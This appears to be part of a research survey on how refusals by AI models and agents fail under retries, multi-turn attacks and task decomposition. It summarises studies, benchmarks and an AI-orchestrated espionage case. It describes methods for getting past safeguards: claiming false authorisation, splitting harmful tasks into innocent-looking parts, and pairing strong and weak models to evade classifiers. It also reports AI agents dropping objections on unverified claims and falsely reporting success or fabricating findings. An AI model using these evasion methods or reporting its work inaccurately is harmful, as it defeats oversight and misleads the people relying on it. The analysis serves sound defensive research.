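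After three rejections, the system carried out the last proposal anyway so that the episode could continue. The researchers counted any resulting violations as unsafe, so this rule didn't hide failures in their experiment. In a real product, the same rule would let an agent get past the safeguard by persisting.

### Multi-turn tests of commercial models

A multi-turn attack is a form of guided retry that keeps the earlier exchanges in the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They work at Cisco, which sells products for securing AI systems. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

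| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The multi-turn rate was higher than the single-turn rate for most models, but 26 to 35 percentage points lower for all three Amazon Nova models. In earlier tests by Cisco on eight open models, the multi-turn rate was two to ten times the single-turn rate.

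The Nova results show why the difference between the columns shouldn't be treated as the effect of adapting. An attacker who can adapt can also ignore the replies and send the same prompts as a blind attacker, so with at least as many attempts, the best adaptive attacker can't do worse. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way, and they did use different material and strategies.

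The percentages aren't estimates of everyday risk either, because Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts that had worked well before and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but the problem remained in July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

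The two Grok rows differ only in whether the model's reasoning was on. Turning it on cut the single-turn rate by 10 percentage points and the multi-turn rate by 45. A single-turn test would have missed most of that benefit, and customers who turn reasoning off, perhaps to save time or money, may not know how much protection they lose.

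## Refusals inside coding and security agents

Researchers designed the attacks in the last section to get past refusals. Other researchers ran into refusals by accident while testing how well agents do security work, and had to decide how their pipelines should handle them. Their records show what happened to those refusals.

### Six refusals in 648 runs

In a penetration test, specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) split this work into stages and tested nine models on each stage, running every model three times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems. Models had to write attack code in 324 runs and repair failed attack code in another 324.

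The models refused in six of these 648 runs (0.93%), four times when writing code and twice when repairing it. They never refused in the three stages where they collected possible weaknesses, filtered them and chose which to try. Yang and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model clearly didn't attempt the task. They then resent the request and left the refusal out of the scores. They don't report whether any model refused a second time.

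Rerunning a task after a refusal is sensible in a study of ability, but it is also a blind retry, and it removes the refusal from the main results.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused three of its 36 requests to write attack code (8%), while the other eight models together refused one of 288. Six of the nine models refused nothing in either stage, but with only 72 runs per model, their true refusal rates could be as high as about 4%. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so these figures are for an older generation of models.

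The models failed far more often because they lacked skill than because they refused. Their attack code succeeded in only 26% of runs on average.

### Refusals that gave way and refusals that mostly held

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a laboratory prototype that prompted a language model for each part of such an attack, ran the output and prompted the model again if the output failed. They ran the prototype ten times in each of three simulated environments, using two open OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and only the larger model ever refused.

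Most of its refusals were on one task, which involved reading files that might contain private information. The table compares the share of requests the larger model refused on this task with the share of runs in which each model completed it.

| Environment | Requests refused, larger model | Runs completed, larger model | Runs completed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 68% | 20% | 90% |
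| Company server | 86% | 10% | 100% |
| Industrial controller | 69% | 40% | 90% |

The larger model refused 86% of requests but still completed the task in some runs. But its refusals were not purely random. In the one run that Raz and colleagues describe in detail, the model refused one follow-up request after another, and the task failed. Such a run adds many refused requests to the count, while a run that succeeds at once adds few answered ones, so the share of requests refused is not the same as the share of runs that refusals stopped.

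On two other tasks, the larger model refused 10% to 20% of requests in the environments where it refused at all. It complied every time the loop automatically retried, even though its refusal was still in its context. Each environment had ten runs, so there were probably no more than a handful of refusals.

The refusals that held did not stop the attack either. When the model refused to read the private files, the program moved on to the next task with less information, and the final message to the victim was less personal. A refusal stops an attack only if the attack can't succeed without the refused step.

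Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because commercial providers block such requests and can suspend the accounts that send them. Their results therefore don't cover the safeguards around commercial models.

### A refusal rate of 42% that was really zero

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. The prompt described the work as an authorised penetration test. If a model refused in one of its first two steps, the controller automatically asked again. If it refused later, the run ended.

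An early draft of the paper reported that Claude had refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which the controller had put in the same category as refusals. These messages arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. In one run, the error came after Claude had carried out four steps under the same prompt.

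The corrected count was zero refusals in 400 runs. Gemini broke into all three services on the server in 85 of its runs, Claude in 61, GPT-4o mini in 56 and Qwen in 25. Because there were no refusals, the study can't show whether an automatic second request overcomes them, despite the abstract's claim that no refusal survived one.

No model refused in any of its hundred runs, which puts each model's true refusal rate below about 3%, but only for this prompt. Erdem didn't test the prompt without the claim of authorisation, so the result doesn't show how much the claim mattered.

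A pipeline can also make the opposite mistake and present a safety block as a technical error. *MobileCybench* (September 2026) tested agents that search for software vulnerabilities, and the provider's safety blocks reached them labelled as API errors. Two agents using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, met 86 of these blocks in 66 runs. Eleven of those runs still succeeded because the agent had saved its working attack before the block or carried on after it.

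Blocks affected at least 14% of the 471 runs with transcripts, which cover all five agents in the benchmark, and a larger share of the runs by the two Claude Code agents. In the two penetration-testing studies, agents refused in at most 1% of runs. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that a provider's filters may now interrupt security agents much more often than trained refusals did a year or two ago. *MobileCybench* does not estimate how many of the other 55 blocked runs would otherwise have succeeded.

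### The same requests in chat and in a workflow

Unlike these studies, a July 2026 test put the same requests to models both in a chat and in a pipeline. Four commercial models complied with about 1% of 204 harmful prompts when asked directly, but with all of them when each goal was spread over the ordinary stages of a software project.

Two experts independently confirmed all 816 harmful results (204 prompts on each of four models), so lenient judging can't explain the difference. The researchers designed the workflow to succeed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary coding agent gives harmful help. But it does mean that a 99% refusal rate in chat put no useful limit on what the same models would do as coding agents.

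A longer task or an agent's tools do not always weaken refusals. *Willing but Unable* (2026) asked code models to insert security flaws into programs. A model with seven billion parameters refused about 5% of the time for short snippets, but about three quarters of the time for longer applications. The paper suggests that longer programs look more like the harmful examples in the model's training. A smaller model that was also tested did not show this effect, refusing 6.7% of the time for short snippets and never for longer applications.

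The software around a model can also make it more cautious. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared agents for scientific work with the models inside them. Under a guided attack on 50 requests, GPT-5.2 refused 10% of them on its own and 40% inside an agent called CACTUS, and the attack success rate fell from 56% to 36%. The AgentHarm results described at the start were also mixed.

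A developer therefore can't predict an agent's refusal rate from the model's rate in chat, or even tell whether it will be higher or lower. The July result shows how large the gap can become when someone arranges the work to widen it.

### What could make an agent refuse less

One possible cause is that technical detail hides a harmful purpose. Copying files or opening a network connection is harmless in most programs, and an agent may see only the instruction to do it. Xu, Feng and colleagues (*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, 2026) collected about 2,200 requests that would produce something harmful but never state a harmful aim. They tested nine agents and found that checking every step caught significantly more harmful cases than refusing at the initial prompt, but still missed some.

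Xu and colleagues also had the model think through its likely actions and their consequences before acting, and this recovered a meaningful part of the improvement from a separate check. The model evidently could recognise some of the harm once it had worked out what the request would lead to, so the improvement may not be only because the check is a better judge than the agent. Safety also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good result in one area is weak evidence of safety in the others.

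In *PentestEval*, models refused less than 1% of the time when writing or repairing attack code, even though the task descriptions openly stated that the code was for attacking a given address. The low refusal rate therefore can't be explained by the code's purpose being hidden from the models.

Another possible cause is the work already in the agent's context. After a model has written most of a program, the next piece may look like routine continuation. *PentestEval* allows a rough check because its requests to repair attack code include existing attack code, while its requests to write it don't. The models refused two of 324 repair requests and four of 324 writing requests. The lower count for repairs fits this explanation, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The July test is also compatible with it, but a workflow differs from a chat in several ways, so the result can't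 isolate the effect of earlier work.

A third explanation is that the model is responding to a program's error report rather than a person's harmful request. Models learn from many examples of correcting their output after an error, and a pipeline's error message may prompt the same behavior. The ransomware prototype seems to support this explanation, because its program treated each refusal that the model later dropped as missing output.

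Chance explains them about as well. If a model refuses 12% of requests for a task, and attempts are independent, it will answer the next request 88% of the time, whatever message the program sends in between. The model ran at temperature 1, so its replies varied from one attempt to the next. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to resend refused requests many times, with and without the failure report, and compare the results.

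A failure report can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) found that when a validator rejected a model's harmless substitutes, the model usually went on to comply fully, refuse fully or explain how to do the task. Requiring a valid result therefore rules out a safe partial answer, and models differ in what they do instead.

### What attackers' own logs contain

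Coding assistants leave logs of prompts on their users' machines, and attackers sometimes leave theirs where others can find them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, draws on a large collection of such logs from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

Talos reports neither the number nor the rate of refusals. It concludes that the safeguards gave little protection on any platform, and that an unverified claim to have permission was often enough to get past them. The individual cases are more informative because they show what happened after a model objected.

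In one case, an operator with little programming knowledge had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. The model began to object as his requests made the real purpose clearer, and it kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic tool. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The longer conversation gave the model more reason to refuse, which is evidence against the idea that accumulated work makes a model more likely to comply. Similarly, in some *MobileCybench* runs, an agent had saved its attack before the block.

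In another case, a Spanish-speaking attacker looking for weaknesses in small apps on Telegram, a messaging service, spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help, but its refusal held. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, so no improvement to the first model's refusals would have prevented this.

A model can also drop an objection without good evidence. In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked a model whether the scheme was legal, and the model called it close to phishing. After the operator made one unverified claim about where the addresses had come from, the model withdrew its objection. It also added a justification that the operator had never offered and that the data contradicted.

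In other sessions, models set reasonable limits, though not consistently. Over 64 sessions, a tester who spoke Brazilian Portuguese had a model run more than 500 shell commands. The model refused to run a third-party exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to make a fake form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, active attacks followed a brief claim of ownership. When users seemed to be novices looking for rewards, models often demanded proof of authorisation but sometimes went ahead after the user merely repeated the claim.

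Some of the cooperation was probably correct. One user had written down the permitted targets and methods of a real bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The model helped produce more than 40 documented findings without objecting, and Talos judged the user to be a legitimate researcher. Talos also found little or no sign of objections in the logs of Hephaestus, a toolkit for unattended intrusions that used decomposition, dividing its work among many agents.

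These logs can't show how often refusals work. Someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves a short log and no malicious tool, and is less likely to attract an investigator's attention. The collection therefore probably overrepresents people who persisted and succeeded. In those people's logs, though, refusals often only delayed the work.

### Failed safeguards or permitted work?

A low refusal rate can mean that a model fails to refuse what it should, or that it has little to refuse. Let $h$ be the share of requests that the developer's policy forbids, $r_f$ the refusal rate on those requests, and $r_a$ the refusal rate on allowed ones. The overall rate is

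$$R=h\,r_f+(1-h)\,r_a$$

The 0.93% in *PentestEval* alone doesn't show how closely refusals matched policy. $R$ would be 1% if policy forbade 1% of the requests and the model refused exactly those, but also if policy forbade all of them and the model refused one in a hundred.

The circumstances favour the first reading for both penetration-testing studies. The researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves for testing, so the work was authorised, and developers allow at least some security work of this kind. A refusal would have wrongly treated the work as unauthorised. But the models could not check whether it was authorised. An honest tester and a criminal can send the same text, and a model that sees nothing else will refuse both equally often. The low refusal rates are therefore weak evidence that safeguards failed in these studies, but good evidence that refusals by these models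 would rarely have stopped someone who lied about being authorised.

The ransomware prototype and the July test differ because their goals were harmful by design. The model in the prototype saw only one ordinary-looking task at a time, which makes its compliance easier to understand, but the safeguard still failed to prevent the result. The same is true of the attack software in the Talos logs. In the bug-bounty case, a refusal would have served no purpose.

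A harmful request that an agent doesn't refuse does not always lead to a harmful answer. In the study of scientific agents, DrugAgent refused 8.7% of harmful requests on average, but the attack success rate was only 1.3%. Most of its replies were therefore neither harmful answers nor refusals that the study's keyword check could detect.

A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. *Willing but Unable* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that refused every request in one set, which made it look incapable of the task. If the developer later weakens the refusals, or an attacker gets around them, an ability that the test did not detect becomes available.

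Researchers could test whether an agent is applying a policy or its safeguard has failed by giving it the same technical tasks with credible authorisation, with none, and with clear signs that the owner has not consented. A model that applies a policy should refuse much more often in the last condition than in the first. If its refusal rate stays near zero in all three, the safeguard has failed. In the Talos logs, the same tools sometimes asked for written permission and sometimes accepted a short sentence instead, so the results would probably fall between these two outcomes.

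## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests

In decomposition, a controller splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, sends them in separate conversations and assembles the answers. Unlike retrying, which has to get past a refusal, this may not trigger one. The model can follow its developer's policy on every request and still help complete a task that the policy forbids.

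*Magnet* (2026), a paper about detecting misuse across sessions, attributes this weakness to agents and many safeguards being stateless. Each agent receives only one part of the task, perhaps with a result it needs from an earlier part, so no agent's context contains the whole task.

### Why checking requests one at a time may not be enough

The argument rests on three premises: a task can be harmful because of how its parts combine, even if no part is harmful; each part has ordinary uses; and a model given one part can't determine what the others are. If all three are true, a rule applied to one request at a time can't block an attacker without also blocking honest users who send the same text.

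Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early formal version. They describe a filter as a function that lets a text through if it belongs to a set $P$ of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it. A harmful text $w$ can then have the form

$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

where every piece $e_i$ belongs to $P$ and $S$ is the structure that joins the pieces. The filter can check each piece, but it never sees $S$, and it doesn't see the other pieces if they come from separate conversations. Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction. Several robots, all forbidden to harm people, each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

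Even a filter that permits only two different replies could leak any text, one bit at a time. But this requires a model that will work on the forbidden text, so the result is weak evidence about a model that refuses. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a perfect filter.

The harm done by blocking a request depends on who sends it. If 10,000 people send a request and three of them are attackers, blocking it turns away 9,997 honest users. If only 20 people send it and ten are attackers, a block is much easier to justify. Requests have ordinary uses to varying degrees, and a developer can reasonably refuse a rare request that mostly serves harmful ends.

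The developer also doesn't have to recognise every part. An attacker needs all the essential parts, so refusing one of them can stop the task if the attacker can't get it elsewhere.

Some tasks can't be split usefully. For example, any text can be divided into letters, but someone who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has to know the structure $S$ and what to ask for. Decomposition therefore mainly helps someone who knows roughly how a task fits together but can't do all of it.

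### Parts that give the task away

In practice, the separate requests often look less harmless than assumed. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained Claude models refused and small open models usually got wrong. To check that the questions had answers, they kept only those that several strong models with weaker safeguards answered the same way. About 1% of the generated questions passed every filter.

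A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then broke each question into sub-questions, sent them to a stronger model, and used the replies to choose an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the sub-questions and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. Both had answered at most 3% of the original questions, so splitting helped a great deal, but more than half of the sub-questions went unanswered. A more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B might have written less revealing sub-questions.

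Sub-questions were harder for a separate classifier to detect than jailbreak prompts. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, sub-questions from the refused questions and from similar questions that models readily answer. They measured how often it ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard scored 60% on sub-questions and 71% on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 76% and 89%.

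The sub-questions therefore contained some evidence of their purpose, but not enough to classify a single request confidently. The test was harder than filtering everyday traffic because both groups came from questions about sensitive subjects. The trained classifier had an advantage, though, because it had seen examples of the same attack.

### Leaving the harmful part to another model

If one part does reveal the purpose, an attacker can give it to a model that won't refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with strong models that had safety training and weaker open models that mostly complied. In one experiment, the goal was to write useful programs with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part, and the weak model did the easy, harmful part.

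Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks. Opus alone succeeded on none, and Llama alone succeeded on 2%. Splitting the tasks helped little without a second model, since Llama succeeded on only 3% when it did both parts itself.

Success depended heavily on the weak model's skill. Paired with Opus, Llama 2 13B succeeded on only 4% of the tasks, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 50%. Mistral was the smaller of the two, but it had succeeded on 24% without Opus.

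These are old models, and the evaluation was imperfect. Claude 3 Opus generated the tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgments because hiring security experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, but the exact percentages are less certain.

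A developer that tests only its own model would miss this kind of misuse, because the model never produces anything harmful. This is another reason to retest existing systems when a better open model comes out.

Brown and colleagues call what the strong model adds *misuse uplift*:

$$\Delta=r_{\text{attack}}-r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly, and its last column shows an improved version of decomposition. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question.

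| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition clearly outperformed the best jailbreak on only two models, GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but this protected it much less against decomposition. This fits the argument that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help when the requests no longer look harmful.

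Guessing inflates the scores in the last column. When Qwen2.5-7B both split the questions and answered the sub-questions, it got 28% to 33% right, so GPT-5's answers added only about 20 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 15. The best-protected models score below chance when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The gain was smaller on cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' lower refusal rates on those questions, which left fewer refusals for decomposition to get around. But they tested only 15 of them, so each question changes the result by almost seven percentage points. The difference between the two fields may not hold up in a larger test.

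An attacker whose own model is already good enough may get no uplift. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both with and without GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with help, but it had refused some questions when asked directly, so part of that rise may come from avoiding those refusals.

### How harmless answers add up

An ordinary attack success rate counts harmful replies. It misses an attacker who works out a dangerous answer from several acceptable replies. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this an inferential adversary and measure what it learns. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before questioning the model, and $p_1$ its confidence afterwards. The leakage is

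$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Only the second rise leaves the attacker fairly sure of the answer, so the logarithm is multiplied by $p_1$, which makes the value for that rise a hundred times as large.

The researchers used small open models to try to extract answers to biology and chemistry questions from a larger model, while Llama Guard filtered both requests and replies. They compared decomposition with a guided retry, in which the small model kept rewriting its prompt to get a direct answer.

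| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, guided retry | Flags per attack, decomposition | Flags per attack, guided retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information in every case, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. It also triggered fewer flags. An attack usually took about six exchanges, and Glukhov and colleagues suggest that decomposition did better because the attacker learned something from each one. A guided retry succeeds only if a single prompt both passes the filter and gets a clear answer.

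The experiment tests a filter more than it tests refusals. Its questions came from WMDP, a public benchmark of potentially dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the benchmark's questions when asked directly. They also found that splitting reduced accuracy on questions that a model is willing to answer.

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how strict a safeguard must be to guarantee a limit on such leakage. Suppose the safeguard ensures that a single exchange leaks at most $\epsilon$ on average. If the answers don't depend on one another in ways that reveal more, $k$ exchanges leak at most $k\epsilon$. Limiting the total to $E$ therefore requires $\epsilon=E/k$, so the limit per exchange gets stricter as the attacker asks more questions.

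One safeguard that achieves this returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise, where

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L},\,1\right)$$

and $L$ is the most that a single answer could leak on average. If $L$ is 0.5 and the limit for 20 exchanges is also 0.5, then $\epsilon$ is 0.025 and $t$ is 5%. An honest user who asked the same kind of question would get an answer one time in 20.

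Blind retry doesn't break this guarantee, because each attempt counts as an exchange. An attacker who asks the same question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, and the average leakage is at most 0.32, below the limit of 0.5. The guarantee covers only 20 attempts, so someone has to count them.

The paper also proves that any safeguard with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn when that knowledge overlaps with what an attacker wants. The guarantee covers the worst possible attacker and set of questions, so a developer willing to accept some risk could lose less usefulness. Privacy researchers faced a similar problem. Removing names from a dataset doesn't make people anonymous if a combination of other details identifies them, so modern methods limit how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person.

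### Agents given the whole task or only its parts

Agents can both answer questions about the parts of a task and carry them out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks such as stealing data, committing financial fraud and tampering with audit records. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a messaging system.

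Each task was split into three to nine subtasks, averaging six. Three guard models, classifiers trained to recognise unsafe requests, rated between 96.5% and 97.3% of the 1,522 subtasks as harmless. A human annotator mostly agreed with them on a sample of 150. Every agent then received each task whole and, in a separate run, as a series of subtasks. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks, so only changes to the simulated systems carried over.

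| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

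A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part of it, so the refusal rate per request was even lower.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused split tasks more than twice as often as the smaller models from the same companies, which may mean that they recognised the harmful purpose more often. Refusals explain only part of their lower completion rates, accounting for 26% of the split tasks that Opus 5 failed and 32% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues concluded that these two models often failed because they overthought the task. They ran each of the two only once.

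The table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the researchers designed every task to be easy to split and had the subtasks worded to conceal their purpose. They also tested three of the agents on an older benchmark whose tasks weren't designed for splitting. Splitting reduced refusals by about half to two thirds on that benchmark, compared with more than 90% for the same agents on DecompBench. Real tasks probably vary at least as much in how well they split.

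Completing the whole tasks also required a capable model. A small Llama model with its refusals removed didn't refuse any of them, but it failed to complete any. An attacker with only that model would have needed a stronger one, and splitting the tasks made the stronger models usable.

Agents that did refuse part of a task never fully completed that task. The subtasks were fixed in advance, so the controller couldn't look for a substitute for a refused one.

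The guard models might have stopped some tasks too. If a guard has an independent 3% chance of flagging each subtask, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged part ($1-0.97^6$). If flags cluster in the same tasks, the share is lower. Kothamasu and colleagues didn't measure how often the guards would flag ordinary office work, so it isn't clear how much legitimate work would also be stopped if every task with a flagged part were blocked.

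### An espionage campaign built from small tasks

Attackers already use decomposition, as in the case of the intrusion toolkit in the Talos logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case. The company detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

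People chose the targets, and a framework built around Claude Code divided the work into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. As the pipeline's controller, the framework tracked progress, combined results from different sessions, and used those results to determine the next requests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

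Besides splitting the task, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Claude helped coordinate the operation, so some instances probably saw much more than one small task. For those instances, a false explanation for the whole operation may have mattered more than how innocent the parts looked.

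The attack's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused a task or whether the attackers had to replace any parts. The case therefore shows that splitting up a task can contribute to a real attack, but not how much it contributed to this one's success.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

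### How a verifier helps with a split task

Jones and colleagues included a verifier and a limit on rounds in their definition of the attacker. When a task is split, testing the final result shows that something went wrong but not where. If the controller can test each part, it can identify which one failed and keep the rest.

Suppose a task has $m$ parts, each succeeds with probability $s$, and the attempts are independent. A controller that can check only the final result has to run all the parts again after every failure. On average, it needs

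$$\frac{m}{s^m}$$

requests to complete the task. A controller that can check each part needs only $m/s$. With six parts that each succeed 80% of the time, the averages are about 23 requests and 7.5. If each part succeeds only half the time, they are 384 and 12.

The benefit is also large with a small attempt budget. If the controller sends each of the six parts once, it completes the task 26% of the time. If it can check each part and try it up to three times, it succeeds 95% of the time:

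$$\left(1-(1-0.8)^3\right)^6\approx 0.95$$

A refused part counts as a failed part in this calculation. In DecompBench, one refusal prevented full success, but a controller that knows which part the model refused could use its remaining attempts on that part. How much this would help depends on whether the refused part was essential. In a small test on an open model, Brown and colleagues found that trying to overcome refusals of individual sub-questions raised accuracy only from 84% to 87%, perhaps because the other answers were usually enough.

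DecompBench contains failures that a check between steps might have caught. In one task, the agent had to get information from several simulated employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, which made every later step useless. The agent checked nothing and reported success throughout, but when the researchers inspected the final result, they found none of the required changes.

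When GPT-5-mini failed without refusing, the first error came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time. Most of the work was done by then, so a controller that could find the error would have had little to repeat.

An agent can know which part failed and still not fix it. In another task, the agent tried to add records to a database, which rejected every attempt with an error. The agent kept making the same kind of mistake until it ran out of steps.

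Parts can also pass their own tests but fail to work together, so the controller needs a test of the whole task. As with single answers, this test is usually much quicker for software than for laboratory work.

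## What training and single-exchange filters would have to achieve

A refusal rate describes a single attempt, so a standard for pipelines has to cover the whole run. One workable definition of *robust refusal* is that an attacker who makes up to $N$ attempts at a harmful goal succeeds with probability at most $\delta$. The developer also has to state what kind of attacker this bound covers and what counts as success.

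For independent attempts at one request, the bound translates directly into a limit on the success rate per attempt:

$$1-(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}\approx\frac{\delta}{N}$$

To keep the attacker's total chance of success at or below 1% over 10,000 attempts, $p$ has to be about one in a million, which means refusing 99.9999% of the time. A refusal rate of 99.99% would give the attacker a 63% chance of success. A program sending three requests a second can make 10,000 attempts in under an hour.

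An average refusal rate can't establish whether a model meets this standard, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend that tests of a defence report both success at a stated budget and the rate per attempt.

Direct testing can hardly confirm a $p$ of one in a million. Under the earlier rule of about $300N$ failures in a row, a tester would need three million failed attempts at each request. A developer would instead have to measure each safeguard separately and multiply the results, or extrapolate from a smaller test. Both methods rely on assumptions about how failures are distributed.

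### Why one in a million is not enough against a guided attacker

The limit on $p$ assumes that the attacker learns nothing. If $q_k$ is again the chance that attempt $k$ succeeds after all the earlier ones failed, the total chance of success can't exceed

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}q_k$$

Keeping this sum below 1% is therefore enough, but it requires $q_k$ to average one in a million over the entire run.

Even very slow learning breaks that condition. Suppose the first attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.001. The attacker's overall chance of having succeeded passes 50% after about 6,500 attempts, and success is almost certain by the 10,000th. Without learning, the overall chance after 10,000 attempts would be about 1%.

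Real attackers can learn much faster. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested two automated attackers on 100 harmful cyber objectives. The target was Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. Both attackers used feedback, and Beam's defences stayed fixed. The older attacker needed 131 queries per objective to succeed on half of them, and the newer one needed 30. At 256 queries per objective, the older attacker had succeeded on 54% and the newer one on 84%.

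A bound on total success therefore holds only for attackers up to a certain strength, and a developer has to measure it again as stronger attackers appear.

### Training on the harm in the answer

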